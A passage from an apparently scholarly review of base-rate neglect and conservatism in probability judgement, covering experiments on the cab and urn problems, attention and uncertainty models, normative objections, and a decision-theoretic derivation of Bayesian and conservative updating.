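Tversky and Kahneman tested this idea with a revised cab problem. The two companies are about equal in size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents and Blue cabs in 15%. The arithmetic is the same, but readers can now infer from the base rate that Green drivers are careless. People overreacted to the witness much less in this version.

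Kopp's experiment included a similar version, in which the base rate came from the number of drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents. This causal wording made little difference. With one witness, the average answer was 65%, compared with 60% for the ordinary cab problem and 38% under Bayes' rule. His statistical comparison favoured, by about ten to one, models in which the causal wording had no effect. The sample was small and the wording differed from Tversky and Kahneman's, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it does suggest that making a base rate causal isn't enough by itself to get people to use it.

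Kopp also reworded his problems in terms of relative frequencies, and this didn't help either. The average answer to the ordinary cab problem with one witness rose from 60% to 77%, further from the correct 38%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted that people would do no better with relative frequencies than with probabilities. A relative frequency such as "80% of the time" leaves out the counts that make the arithmetic easy.

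### Attention to one feature at a time

Bordalo and colleagues, who are economists, explain the clusters in their data by attention. In their model, a person simplifies a problem by attending to some of its features and dropping the rest, then correctly calculates the answer to the simplified problem. For the urn problem, the model allows these possibilities:

| What the person attends to | The question they in effect answer | Answer |
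|---|---|---|
| The choice of urn | How often does the computer choose urn A? | 25% |
| The colour of the ball | How likely is green from urn A, compared with urn B? | 80% |
| Whether ball and urn match | How often does a ball have its urn's main colour? | 80% |
| None of these | Is it one urn or the other? | 50% |
| The choice of urn and the colour | Which urn did this green ball come from? | 57% |

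The "match" feature is Kahneman and Tversky's resemblance, which they treated as a general way of judging probability. Here it is one of several features that compete for attention.

Two things draw attention to a feature, apart from differences between individuals. One is prominence, which is how strongly the wording of the problem brings the feature to mind. The other is contrast, or how sharply the feature favours one hypothesis over the other:

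contrast = |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)]

Here P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities a person would calculate for the two hypotheses from the features they attend to. Attending to the choice of urn gives 25% and 75%, a contrast of 0.5. Attending to the colour gives 80% and 20%, a contrast of 0.6. Attending to both, which is correct, gives 25% × 80% = 20% for urn A and 75% × 20% = 15% for urn B. The contrast is then only 0.14, because the base rate and the ball's colour favour different urns and nearly cancel. This low contrast may be why few people combine them.

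In Grether's formula, a stronger signal doesn't change the weight on the prior, but the attention model predicts that more people will drop the base rate, because a stronger signal has more contrast. Bordalo and colleagues tested this prediction with a base rate of 15%, which has a contrast of 0.7. Raising the accuracy of the signal from 70% to 90% doubled its contrast from 0.4 to 0.8. The share of people who answered with the base rate fell from 33% to 23%, and more people answered with the accuracy of the signal. The share near the correct answer did not rise.

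They also changed the wording while keeping the numbers. In a new urn problem, they called the containers the Green Jar and the Blue Jar and told participants that a marble matched the colour of its jar about 80% of the time. The ratio of answers at 80% to answers at the base rate rose from 0.8 in the original urn problem to 2.2 in the new one, so a small change in wording made people treat an urn problem much like a cab problem. Conversely, more people answered with the base rate when the cab problem described the witness as "very unreliable", right "only about 80%" of the time, and stressed that the large majority of cabs were Blue. This result is weaker evidence, since a reasonable person might take "very unreliable" as a reason to doubt the 80%.

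Participants also described how they had reached their answers and chose from a list what they had attended to. Those who reported attending only to the choice of urn were 42 percentage points more likely to answer with the base rate. But people may have described their reasoning to fit an answer they had already given, a concern Bordalo and colleagues raise. The changes of wording are better evidence, because the experimenters decided who saw which version.

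People can also overlook a hypothesis. When the question asked only how likely it was that the ball came from urn A, without mentioning urn B, the share of people who answered 20% rose from 7% to 19%. These people multiplied 25% by 80% and stopped. Their answer is lower than the base rate, even though the green ball is evidence for urn A. Bordalo and colleagues believe they were the first to identify this error, but Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had already found that the same multiplication was their students' most common mistake. The newer experiment adds a way to induce the error more often.

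Many more people solved the problem when it was stated in counts, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage would expect. But when the question left out urn B, 20% became the most common answer even with counts. So counts seem to help partly because the usual question reminds people that there is an alternative.

A similar argument applies to larger samples, which have more features than anyone can attend to. Five green balls and four blue ones are as informative as one green ball, but 40% of people answered with the base rate after seeing the nine balls, compared with 27% after seeing one. Two green balls should raise the probability of urn A from 57% to 84%, but the average answer was 53%, almost the same as for one ball. Kopp's participants responded just as little to three balls.

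The model's main weakness is that it does not determine how prominent a feature will be in a given wording, so researchers have to estimate prominence from people's answers or measure it separately. The model can therefore explain almost any shift in answers between two versions of a problem after the fact, but it predicts a shift in advance only where researchers can guess which words will stand out.

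In Kopp's own model, the base rate and the signal also compete for attention, but more simply. The model uses Grether's formula but requires c and d to sum to 1, so more weight on one means less on the other. Under Bayes' rule they sum to 2, so nobody in Kopp's model can weigh both properly. Benjamin's averages for single samples sum to about 0.8, not far from Kopp's 1, but his averages for signals that arrive one at a time sum to 1.4.

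### Uncertainty about the answer

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) start from the fact that people often don't trust their own calculations. In Bordalo and colleagues' summary of Enke and Graeber's model, people perceive a signal's strength imprecisely, so their answers vary, and on average they stay too close to the prior. When two hypotheses start out equally likely, this pulls answers towards the middle of the scale.

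Whether this produces base-rate neglect depends on which answer people move toward when they are unsure. If they move toward the prior, c falls below 1 and d stays at 1, which is pure under-inference. If they move toward 50%, c and d fall by the same proportion, and a rare hypothesis gets too high a probability. In the original cab problem, where the base rate is 15% and the correct answer is 41%, someone who moves halfway to even odds would answer 46%.

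Uncertainty can't explain the usual answer of 80%, because moving from the correct answer of 41% towards either 15% or 50% never takes anyone above 50%. It is therefore a poor explanation for the most famous cases of neglect, though a good one for the caution that Edwards found with poker chips.

The clusters also count against this explanation, because a model of noisy perception predicts answers spread around a central value, and Bordalo and colleagues found most answers at a few separate points. The cluster at 50% in the urn problem almost disappears in the cab problem, which has the same numbers. Bordalo and colleagues use this to argue against the view that the cluster is made up of people who answered 50% because they had no idea. Someone who favours uncertainty as the explanation could answer that a familiar story makes people feel surer, and these data don't rule that out.

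### Two hundred rounds of feedback

If people neglect base rates because they are unsure what to do, they should be willing to learn from experience. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested this in *Mental Models and Learning*. They told 64 students that 15 of 100 projects were successes and that a test identified successes and failures correctly 80% of the time, the same numbers as in the original cab problem. The students stated the probability of success after a positive test and after a negative one, then repeated the task for 200 rounds. In each round the computer drew a new project and showed the test result and whether the project was a success. A record of all past rounds stayed on the screen. Accurate answers improved the chance of winning $25.

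In the first round, 56% of the students neglected the base rate completely, answering 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one. Only 5% gave the correct answers of 41% and 4%. By the last round, the average answer after a positive test had fallen from 64% to 54%, but on average the students still thought that a project with a positive test was more likely to succeed than to fail. About a third of them were within ten points of complete neglect.

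Another 64 students did the same task without knowing the share of successes or the accuracy of the test, so they had to rely on the feedback. After 200 rounds their average answer was 46%, closer to the correct 41% than the average among students who had been given that information. Excluding the informed students who had completely neglected the base rate in the first round removes the difference between the groups.

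Esponda and colleagues ran several variations to find out why:

- When they told students after the first round that their answer was wrong, and changed nothing else, the average after 200 rounds was 43%.
- When students could fix their answers for all remaining rounds and stop watching, only half of those who knew the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, and 4% watched all 200. Among those who did not know the numbers, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% watched to the end.
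- When a table on the screen showed how often projects had succeeded after each test result, the averages were 44% for students who knew the numbers and 41% for those who did not.

The students could learn, but many saw no reason to. They trusted their first answer, paid too little attention to the outcomes and gave them too little weight. Esponda and colleagues estimate that the inattention and the underweighting mattered about equally. The students didn't seem unsure of their calculations. Esponda and colleagues argue that mistakes on problems that feel difficult fade with experience, because people know they may be wrong, while mistakes that come from a confident misunderstanding last. They found support for this in a separate voting problem, where a more complicated description of the options made participants less confident, and those who knew the numbers then learned as well as those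 who didn't.

What the students learned carried over only partly to new problems. At the end of the main experiment, they all faced a problem with a new base rate and test accuracy, and everyone knew both numbers. Students who had known the numbers all along did better than the others, but some of them still neglected the base rate. A follow-up, *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023), studied the simpler principle that belief should rise after a positive signal and fall after a negative one. Most participants violated it at first and learned it from feedback, but only half of those who learned it still followed it when the numbers changed.

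Students who learned only from cases as they occurred came close to the right answer, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's theory predicts for people who collect their own counts. The other group did worse, although it saw the same kind of cases and had the same record on the screen. Experience with counts is therefore not enough when people already trust a wrong answer.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

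Several of these explanations fit the best-known results equally well. Resemblance, causal relevance and attention all predict that people will neglect the base rate in the cab problem. Causal relevance and attention also predict that people will use it more in the urn problem, where choosing an urn is a visible step in producing the ball. Attention and uncertainty both predict conservative average answers in urn problems. Both accounts of counts predict that counts help.

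The experiment with the Green Jar and the Blue Jar best separates causal relevance from attention. The computer still chooses a jar and then draws a marble, so the base rate has the same causal role as before. An explanation based only on causes therefore predicts no change, but many more people neglected the base rate. The experiment doesn't separate attention from resemblance, because naming the jars after colours also makes a green marble seem a better match for the Green Jar. However, a large group of people answer with the base rate and ignore the marble, which is evidence against resemblance as a complete explanation.

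The decisive results on the role of uncertainty are the answers of 80% and the students who stopped watching the feedback. The best test of the role of counts is the diagram of circles, which helped people who still had only percentages to work with.

The results of Tversky and Kahneman's version of the cab problem have two possible explanations. Stating the base rate as a share of accidents gives it a causal meaning, but also makes it more noticeable, because the question is about an accident. Bordalo and colleagues prefer the second explanation, and Kopp's failure to find any effect fits neither well. An experiment could separate the two by making a causal base rate easy to overlook in one version and a non-causal one hard to miss in another.

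## Whether setting a base rate aside is always a mistake

All of these explanations assume that 80% is the wrong answer to the cab problem. Bayes' rule alone doesn't make it wrong, because the rule determines how to get from a prior to a posterior but not which prior to start from. Anyone who calls 80% an error also relies on four premises about the problem:

- The stated frequency (15% of the city's cabs are Green) is the right prior for this cab.
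- The cab in the accident is in effect a random draw from the city's cabs.
- The witness's error rates don't depend on how common Green cabs are.
- The person answering believes the figures.

If any of these fails, a person can give the stated base rate little weight and still follow Bayes' rule exactly. Philosophers and psychologists have disputed all four.

### Which population a case belongs to

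Green cabs make up 15% of all cabs in the city, but the question is about a cab that hit someone at night and drove off. If Green drivers work more nights or drive worse, they account for more than 15% of such accidents. Statisticians call the population behind a frequency its reference class. Any cab belongs to many reference classes, and the share of Green cabs can differ between them.

The dispute grew out of a 1981 article in which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen doubted that experiments could show that people are irrational. Cohen and two other philosophers, Isaac Levi and Ilkka Niiniluoto, questioned whether the city's cabs were the right reference class. Levi called his commentary *Should Bayesians sometimes neglect base rates?* (1981).

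Gigerenzer (1996), in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, describes needing an HIV test for an American green card. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, and the test detected 99% of infections and gave a false alarm for 0.5% of uninfected men. Of 10,000 men, about 52 would test positive, and about two of those, or 4%, would have the virus. But Gigerenzer belonged to several groups with different infection rates and wondered which rate to use. In a group with ten times the infection rate, about 28% of the men who test positive would have the virus.

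Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes between being permitted to adopt a base rate as one's own probability and being required to. He also allows for indeterminate probabilities, where the evidence doesn't determine a single number. If a juror can say only that the prior probability of a Green cab is between 10% and 50%, the probability after the witness's report is between 31% and 80%. Kyburg (1996), in *Probabilistic fallacies*, adds that people who seem unwilling to use a base rate may have a different reference class in mind. For this reason, Okasha (2001), in *Bayes, Levi, and the taxicabs*, denies that answers to the cab problem show whether people have reasoned by Bayes' theorem.

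The objection shows that priors other than 15% are defensible, but it does little to justify an answer of 80%. That answer requires a prior of 50%, and Green cabs would cause half of the accidents only if each Green cab were nearly six times as likely as a Blue cab to cause one. Someone who knows nothing about the two companies' drivers has no reason to assume this.

Experimenters can also supply a better reference class. In *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016), a textbook chapter, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum reports a version of the cab problem that uses Blue cabs' share of night-time accidents over the previous two years as the base rate. Each of 153 people judged many combinations of base rate and testimony. When the base rate was 85% and a witness who was right 80% of the time said "Green", the average answer for the probability of a Blue cab was 48%, and the correct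 answer was 58%. When the base rate was 15% and the same witness said "Blue", the average answer was 53%, and the correct answer was 41%. People used the base rate but gave it too little weight relative to the witness.

Bar-Hillel's question about suicides avoids the problem, because it is about one age group and gives the share of single people in that group. The median answer was still far too high.

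### Whether anyone drew the case at random

Even the base rate for the right population is a poor guide if somebody picked the case for a reason. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, mention a German television programme in which experts guess a contestant's profession. The producers choose the contestants, so an expert who started from how common each profession is would do badly.

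In the engineer-lawyer study, Kahneman and Tversky told participants that they had drawn the descriptions at random from a set of 100, but they had actually written them to fit a stereotype or to be uninformative. A participant who suspected this had good reason to ignore the base rate.

Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated the study with 97 students in Constance. About half read that the descriptions came from a random draw, as in the original. The others saw ten sheets of paper, each marked E for engineer or L for lawyer on one side, in the proportions of the base rate. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the student drew one and read the description on the other side. (Every sheet in an urn carried the same description, which the students couldn't notice because they drew only once from each urn.)

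The average answers of the two base-rate groups differed by 9.8 percentage points when students only read about the random draw, and by 17.3 points when they drew the descriptions themselves. On a scale where 0 is complete neglect and 1 is what Bayes' rule requires, the use of the base rate rose from 0.35 to 0.63. For Dick, the man with the uninformative description, it rose from almost 0 to 0.56. So doubts about sampling, or inattention to it, probably explain part of the neglect in the original study, but some neglect remained even when students drew the descriptions themselves.

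The replication also exposed a weakness in the original test. If a description fits engineers far better than lawyers, even a perfect Bayesian will barely respond to the base rate. Suppose 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers fit a description. The correct probability that the person is an engineer is then 99% with 70 engineers and 93% with 30. For a milder description that fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the probabilities are 80% and 43%. The base rate should therefore have affected answers less for Kahneman and Tversky's stereotypes than for the descriptions of real people that Gigerenzer and colleagues mostly used. This can't explain the answers about Dick, because the base rate should matter most when a description is uninformative.

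Neglect disappeared in a second experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues. They told 48 students how many of its 34 games a soccer team had won in a season and the half-time score of one game, which they said they had picked at random. The students estimated the probability that the team had won that game. Their median answers fitted Bayes' rule with the base rate at full weight and a likelihood ratio of 2 for a one-goal lead. The ratio was about 3 in 306 real games, so the students gave the score too little weight but did not neglect the base rate. Nor did another 144 students, who each saw only one base rate.

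The soccer result doesn't isolate the effect of random sampling, because a team's record is evidence of how good the team is, which gives the base rate a causal meaning. Soccer fans also have practice at this kind of judgment, since they revise their expectations at half-time every week.

### A witness who knows which cabs are common

Birnbaum objected in 1983 that the witness's accuracy in the court's test may not carry over to the night of the accident. In the textbook version, the test used equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. On the street, a witness who knows that few of the city's cabs are Green may want a clearer view before he says "Green", which would change his error rates.

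A standard model from the study of perception shows how much this could matter. Suppose the witness's impression of a cab's colour varies from one sighting to the next, following a bell curve, and he says "Green" when the impression is green enough. If he sets the threshold to make as few mistakes as possible when 15% of cabs are Green, he calls 43% of the Green cabs "Green" but only 3% of the Blue ones. A report of "Green" then has a likelihood ratio of about 14 instead of 4, and the probability that the cab was Green is 71%. On these assumptions, the usual answer of 80% is closer to that than the textbook answer of 41%.

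However, people give much the same answer where this defence fails. In one of Bar-Hillel's versions, the witness named the larger company, and the median answer was still 80%, the same as his reliability. If 85% of cabs belong to that company, the correct answer is 96% for a witness with fixed error rates and about 90% for one who adjusts his threshold. An answer of 80% is wrong in both cases, because testimony that the cab came from the larger company should not lower the probability below 85%. Many problems also have no witness who could adjust. Esponda and colleagues used a computerised test with fixed accuracy, and most of their students still neglected the base rate completely at first.

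A witness who identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time is right 80% of the time overall, whatever the mix of cabs. In that sense, anyone who feels that his reliability shouldn't depend on the number of Green cabs is right. But the question is how likely he is to be right when he says "Green", and that does depend on the mix. If 15 of every 100 cabs are Green, he is right 41% of the time when he says "Green" and 96% of the time when he says "Blue".

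### Doubting the stated figure

Participants may also disbelieve the base rate or doubt that it still holds. The psychologist Funder (1996) complained that experimenters present base rates as if they "might as well come from God". Outside the laboratory, a belief about a group may be false, in which case using it makes judgements worse.

Welsh and Navarro (2007), in *Seeing is Believing*, argue that people should discount a base rate if it comes from another place, if it is old, if somebody else collected it, or if it rests on few observations. They give the example of a traveller who has seen 999 swans in Europe, all white, and then flies to Australia, where the first swan is black. Of the swans the traveller has seen, 99.9% are white, but it would be foolish to expect the next Australian swan to be white with that probability.

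They tested this with 20 people who imagined surveying an alien planet. In one scenario, earlier observations had found that 50 of 200 predators were dangerous, and a new sample found 3 of 4. What share of predators is dangerous? If both samples deserve equal trust, the answer is 53 out of 204, or 26%. In some scenarios, the participant's own team had collected the earlier data recently in the same place. In others, the data were old and came from someone else in a different place. Welsh and Navarro estimated how many new observations one old observation was worth to participants:

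estimate = (t × old rate × old sample size + new rate × new sample size) / (t × old sample size + new sample size)

Here t is the trust in the old data, and t = 1 means full trust. The sample sizes were also adjusted, because people treated large samples as smaller than they were. When the story encouraged trust, t was 0.94 for a base rate of 25% and 1.41 for one of 75%. When it encouraged distrust, t was about 0.25 in both cases. In a second experiment, where the original data were 15 cases out of 20, a different location cut t to about a third, and old data or another collector cut it to about two thirds.

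People therefore adjust the weight of a base rate for sensible reasons. In their 2012 article, also called *Seeing is believing*, Welsh and Navarro argue that neglect is often the right strategy. But the 2007 analysis covered only the 14 participants whose estimates all lay between the two samples' rates. Their average estimates were too close to the new sample in 23 of the 24 scenarios, including nearly all of those that encouraged trust in the base rate. Every participant also saw both kinds of story, which drew attention to the differences in reliability. Welsh and Navarro say they don't know whether people trust a base rate that comes with no cues about its reliability, as in the classic problems.

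A single answer can't tell distrust from neglect. Take the store where 20% of bags are red and a test that is right 75% of the time gives "red". Suppose a customer thinks it even odds that the 20% figure applies to this bag, and would otherwise say 50%. Their prior is 35%, halfway between the two figures. The prior odds are 35 to 65, the "red" result multiplies them by 3, and the posterior is 62%. Another customer believes the figure completely but neglects the prior with a d of 0.5, and answers 60%. The doubter has followed Bayes' rule and the neglecter has not. Researchers could tell them apart with other questions:

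| Situation | Doubter | Neglecter |
|---|---|---|
| One "red" result | 62% | 60% |
| No test yet | 35% | 20% |
| One "red" result, stated base rate of 1% | 51% | 23% |
| Ten "red" results, one at a time | over 99.9% | 90% |
| One "red" result, after watching the random choice of bag | 43% | 60% |

The doubter's prior can't fall below 25%, however rare red bags are said to be, so an extreme base rate distinguishes the doubter from the neglecter. The doubter also discounts the stated base rate only once, while the neglecter discounts their own previous belief each time a result arrives. The last row assumes that watching the draw removes all doubt about the base rate.

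When Kahneman and Tversky asked for a probability without describing the person, the median answers were 30% and 70%, exactly the stated base rates. In the replication by Gigerenzer and colleagues, students who had only read about the random draw gave average answers of 28% and 69%. People who doubted the base rates would have stayed closer to 50%. This evidence is imperfect, because people may just repeat the only number they have.

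Birnbaum's experiment provides a stricter test, because the same people judged cases with and without a witness. He used a computer to find the priors and witness error rates that made Bayes' rule fit the answers best. The best-fitting priors ran only from 26% to 49%, although the stated base rates ran from 15% to 85%, as if people barely believed the stated figures. But when there was no witness, the answers followed the base rate much more closely than these priors would predict. People used the base rate when they had nothing else to go on, which suggests neglect more than distrust.

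### Experiments that avoid most of the objections

Most of these objections don't apply to experiments with random draws. The prior is the known chance of picking each container, so nobody has to choose a reference class. The selection is random, and a bag with 70% red chips keeps that share however often the experimenter picks it. Participants may still distrust the draws, particularly when a computer makes them, but this is much less likely when participants watch balls come out of a cage, as they did in Grether's 1992 experiments.

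Benjamin's review found that people still give the prior too little weight in most such experiments, though not in all. The neglect is also milder than in the cab problem, and the objections may account for part of that difference.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argues more broadly that most supposed errors, including base-rate neglect, only look like violations of probability theory because researchers have ignored the difference between a single case and a relative frequency. For statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency, the probability that this particular cab was Green doesn't exist, so no answer can be wrong.

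This objection largely doesn't apply to the experiment by Esponda and colleagues. The computer drew a new project in each round, so the share of successes among projects with a positive test was a frequency, and the students could check it against the record on their screens. On average, students who had known the figures from the start still ended with estimates well above that share.

### Whether researchers oversold the fallacy

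Jonathan Koehler made the fullest case against the standard view in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996), arguing that researchers had overstated the fallacy.

His empirical claim was that people almost always use base rates to some extent. They use them more when they learn them from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual case. His normative claim was that few real problems fit the textbook model well enough for Bayes' theorem to identify a mistake, particularly if researchers haven't checked its assumptions or asked what people are trying to achieve. He also criticised researchers for using clear, certain base rates when real ones are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. He added that people can sometimes ignore a base rate without losing accuracy because their other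 information already reflects it, as the counts in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's problems do.

The commentators disagreed about how far to take Koehler's critique. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) goes further than Koehler, suggesting that information outside the laboratory may not divide neatly into base rates and evidence about the individual, so the fallacy may not even be defined there. In *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), Thomsen and Borgida found the critique persuasive but thought Koehler might have overstated it, and they defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. In *Nuancing should not imply neglecting* (1996), Howard Margolis agreed that the results need more careful interpretation but warned against treating them as "explained away".

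The empirical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Benjamin's estimate of 0.60 for d means that people use base rates, as Koehler says, but use them too little. The data therefore refute both the hypothesis that people ignore base rates and the hypothesis that they use them as Bayes' rule requires, and which result researchers emphasize depends on which hypothesis they start from. Koehler (1997), in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, accepted this point but argued that the Bayesian starting hypothesis was no longer appropriate. That seems right for problems in which nobody can say what the correct prior is, but in an urn experiment the experimenter knows it, so the Bayesian answer is still a fair standard.

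### When conservatism is sensible

*The importance of being conservative* (Navon, 1978) similarly defends the opposite error, giving a signal too little weight. Winkler and Murphy had already suggested that people bring habits into the laboratory from a world where information overlaps and is unreliable. Navon proved that ignoring this overlap and unreliability usually makes beliefs too extreme.

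In the bag test, two independent "red" results raise the probability of a red bag from 20% to 69%. If the second result instead has a 50% chance of being a copy of the first, two "red" results have a joint likelihood ratio of 4.2 instead of 9, and the correct answer is 51%. Unreliable data have a similar effect. If the test is broken one time in five and then gives either colour at random, a single "red" result has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 instead of 3, and the correct answer is 37% instead of 43%.

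People often don't know whether their data are unreliable or dependent on one another, or how badly. Navon therefore interprets conservatism as a useful way to compensate, and he shows that several laboratory findings fit a process that is optimal for such data.

This defence has the same limit as the defences of base-rate neglect. Phillips and Edwards's participants knew how the chips were drawn, so they had nothing to compensate for. At most, Navon's argument shows that the habit is reasonable but was misapplied in that experiment. It also doesn't justify the over-inference from weak signals that Augenblick and colleagues found, because people who routinely allow for unreliable data should discount weak signals as well as strong ones.

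## How conditional preferences reveal beliefs, and how they represent conservatism

In most of the experiments so far, people stated their beliefs as probabilities. Decision theorists usually infer beliefs from choices instead, because people may not act on the number they write down, which they may have copied from the question. Many people also never put numbers on their beliefs, but still act on them when they buy insurance or carry an umbrella. Economists care about beliefs mainly because beliefs help explain choices.

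This approach owes most to the statistician Leonard Savage and his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. According to *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026), the theory takes a person's preferences among uncertain options as given and derives both a utility function and probabilities from them.

### States, events and acts

A state is a complete description of how things might be, and the state space is the set of all states. An event is a subset of the state space. Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, uses an example with four states, which fits a store of red and blue bags with new numbers. The bag is red (R) or blue (B), and a test gives the result "red" (r) or "blue" (b). Before the test, a person gives the four combinations these probabilities:

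| | Result "red" (r) | Result "blue" (b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bag (R) | 4/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Blue bag (B) | 1/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 |

The prior probability of a red bag is therefore 62.5%. The test gives "red" for four fifths of red bags and "blue" for two thirds of blue ones. A signal is an event in this framework, because someone who hears "red" learns that the true state is one of the two in the "red" column.

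An act is an option described by the outcome it yields in each state. A bet that pays $100 if the bag is red yields $100 in two of the states and nothing in the other two. A certain $75 is also an act, with the same outcome in every state. In the theory of subjective expected utility, a person ranks acts as if they had a probability μ(s) for each state s and a utility u(x) for each outcome x. They prefer the act f with the highest value of

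U(f) = sum over all states s of μ(s) × u(f(s))

An observer can work out a person's probabilities from their choices. Suppose the person can choose between the bet on a red bag and a lottery ticket that wins $100 with a known probability p. The observer varies p until the person has no preference between them. Both options lead to $100 or nothing, so the person's feelings about money don't affect the choice, and their probability of a red bag must equal p. This assumes that $100 is worth the same to them whatever the colour of the bag.

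### Preferences before and after learning something

A single ranking of acts reveals a person's beliefs at one moment. To study how beliefs change, theorists use a separate ranking for each event that the person might learn. f ≽ g means that the person now considers f at least as good as g, and f ≽_A g means that they do so after learning that event A has occurred. The ranking ≽_A is called a conditional preference, and it reveals the person's beliefs after learning A, written μ_A, in the same way that ≽ reveals their current beliefs.

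So far the rankings could be unrelated. Two conditions connect them, and the more important one is easiest to state using a spliced act, fAg, which yields what f yields if A occurs and what g yields otherwise. If f is the bet on a red bag, g is the certain $75 and A is the event that the test gives "red", then fAg is a plan to take the bet after "red" and the $75 after "blue".

Dynamic consistency means that people later want to carry out the plans they now prefer. Someone who considers fAg at least as good as g would now choose to swap g for f if A occurred. If they are dynamically consistent, they still consider f at least as good as g once they learn A:

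if fAg ≽ g, then f ≽_A g

The condition applies to every event A that the person considers possible.

Consequentialism means that after learning A, people care only about what acts yield within A:

if f(s) = g(s) for every state s in A, then f ∼_A g

Here ∼_A means that the person is indifferent after learning A. For example, someone who has heard "red" no longer cares what an act would have paid after "blue".

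In Kovach's formulation, dynamic consistency implies consequentialism. If f and g agree on A, then fAg is the same act as g, so f ≽_A g, and swapping f and g gives g ≽_A f. Economists list the two conditions separately because some versions of dynamic consistency compare only acts that agree outside A, and those versions don't imply consequentialism.

### Why Bayes' rule follows

A person who maximises subjective expected utility both before and after learning any event satisfies dynamic consistency and consequentialism if and only if they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gave the first explicit proof of this in a setting where all the probabilities come from preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency "the primary justification for Bayesian updating".

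The main step is short. The acts fAg and g are identical outside A, so the states outside A add the same amount to both expected utilities and cancel. The person therefore considers fAg at least as good as g exactly when

sum over s in A of μ(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ sum over s in A of μ(s) × u(g(s))

Dividing both sides by μ(A), the probability of A, doesn't change which side is larger, but it turns each weight into μ(s) / μ(A), the Bayesian posterior of s. So the plans people make before learning A rank acts by the Bayesian posterior. Dynamically consistent people rank every pair of acts the same way after learning A, and two expected-utility rankings that always agree have the same probabilities. In the example, the states in the "red" column have prior probabilities of 4/8 and 1/8. Dividing them by 5/8 gives 80% for a red bag and 20% for a blue one.

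Someone who isn't dynamically consistent can lose money whatever happens. Suppose a person cares only about the expected amount of money and has the prior in the table, but after "red" puts the probability of a red bag at 71.25% instead of 80%. They start with a certain $75. The plan to take the $100 bet after "red" and keep the $75 after "blue" is worth about $78 to them, so they will pay $1 to swap. If the test then gives "red", they value the bet at only $71.25 and will pay another $1 to get the $75 back. They end up with $73 after "red" and $74 after "blue", though they could have kept $75. A person who foresaw this change of mind would refuse the first trade. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, defend a related condition with a similar story about a bookmaker.

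The theorem concerns people's own probabilities, which may differ from the experimenter's. Someone who has always thought the test worse than its stated accuracy will revise less than the experimenter expects, but if their early bets reflect that low opinion, they are dynamically consistent. The same applies to someone who has always overrated the test. Noor and Yang point out that checking dynamic consistency is enough to tell whether an apparently non-Bayesian person can be described as a Bayesian with a different view of the signal. In this framework, conservatism is a conflict between a person's plans and their later choices, which is narrower than the gap between stated and correct probabilities that Edwards measured.

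### Dynamic Conservatism

Kovach wanted a condition on choices that allows only conservatism. He kept expected utility and weakened dynamic consistency, illustrating the change with an example about energy policy.

Suppose a woman supports coal power but concedes that alternative energy would be better if climate change is occurring. Let f be using alternative energy, g using coal, and A the event that climate change is occurring. Her concession means that fAg ≽ g. She then learns of the scientific consensus that climate change is occurring. If she is dynamically consistent, she switches to alternative energy, but if she is conservative, she may not fully believe the news and may still prefer coal.

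Now suppose that she supported alternative energy from the start. The news agrees with the preference she already had, and it would be absurd for her to respond by switching to coal, however conservative she is. Conservatism can therefore explain a failure to follow a plan only when the plan conflicts with the person's initial preference. Kovach's axiom of Dynamic Conservatism states this for any event A that the person considers possible:

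if f ≽ g and fAg ≽ g, then f ≽_A g

If both initial preferences are strict, so is the preference after A. Dynamic consistency requires only fAg ≽ g for the same conclusion, so Dynamic Conservatism is the weaker condition.

Suppose choosing the right energy source is worth the same whichever source it is, so the woman prefers alternative energy when she thinks climate change is more likely than not. If her prior is 30% and the news moves her only a fifth of the way to certainty, she reaches 44% and still prefers coal. If her prior is 60%, she prefers alternative energy even if she ignores the news completely.

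### A belief between the prior and the Bayesian posterior

Kovach proves that a person who maximises expected utility before and after every event satisfies Dynamic Conservatism if and only if their beliefs after A have the form

μ_A = δ(A) × prior + (1 − δ(A)) × Bayesian posterior

where δ(A) is between 0 and 1. He calls δ(A) the degree of conservatism. It is the share of the old prior that survives in the new belief. A person with a δ(A) of 0 is Bayesian, and one with a δ(A) of 1 ignores the information.

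The axiom leads to an average because its two premises describe how two different beliefs rank the acts. The preference f ≽ g gives the ranking under the prior, and, by the cancelling argument above, fAg ≽ g gives the ranking under the Bayesian posterior. Whenever both rank f at least as high as g, the person's new belief must do so too. Kovach shows that if the new belief were not a weighted average of the two, it would reverse their shared ranking of some pair of acts. He suggests imagining two selves, one that never learns and one that is Bayesian, whose disagreements the person settles by compromise.

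In the four-state example, a person with a δ of 0.5 who hears "red" ends up with the beliefs in the last column:

| State | Prior | Bayesian posterior after "red" | Belief with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bag, "red" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Blue bag, "red" | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.1625 |
| Red bag, "blue" | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Blue bag, "blue" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Total for a red bag | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.7125 |

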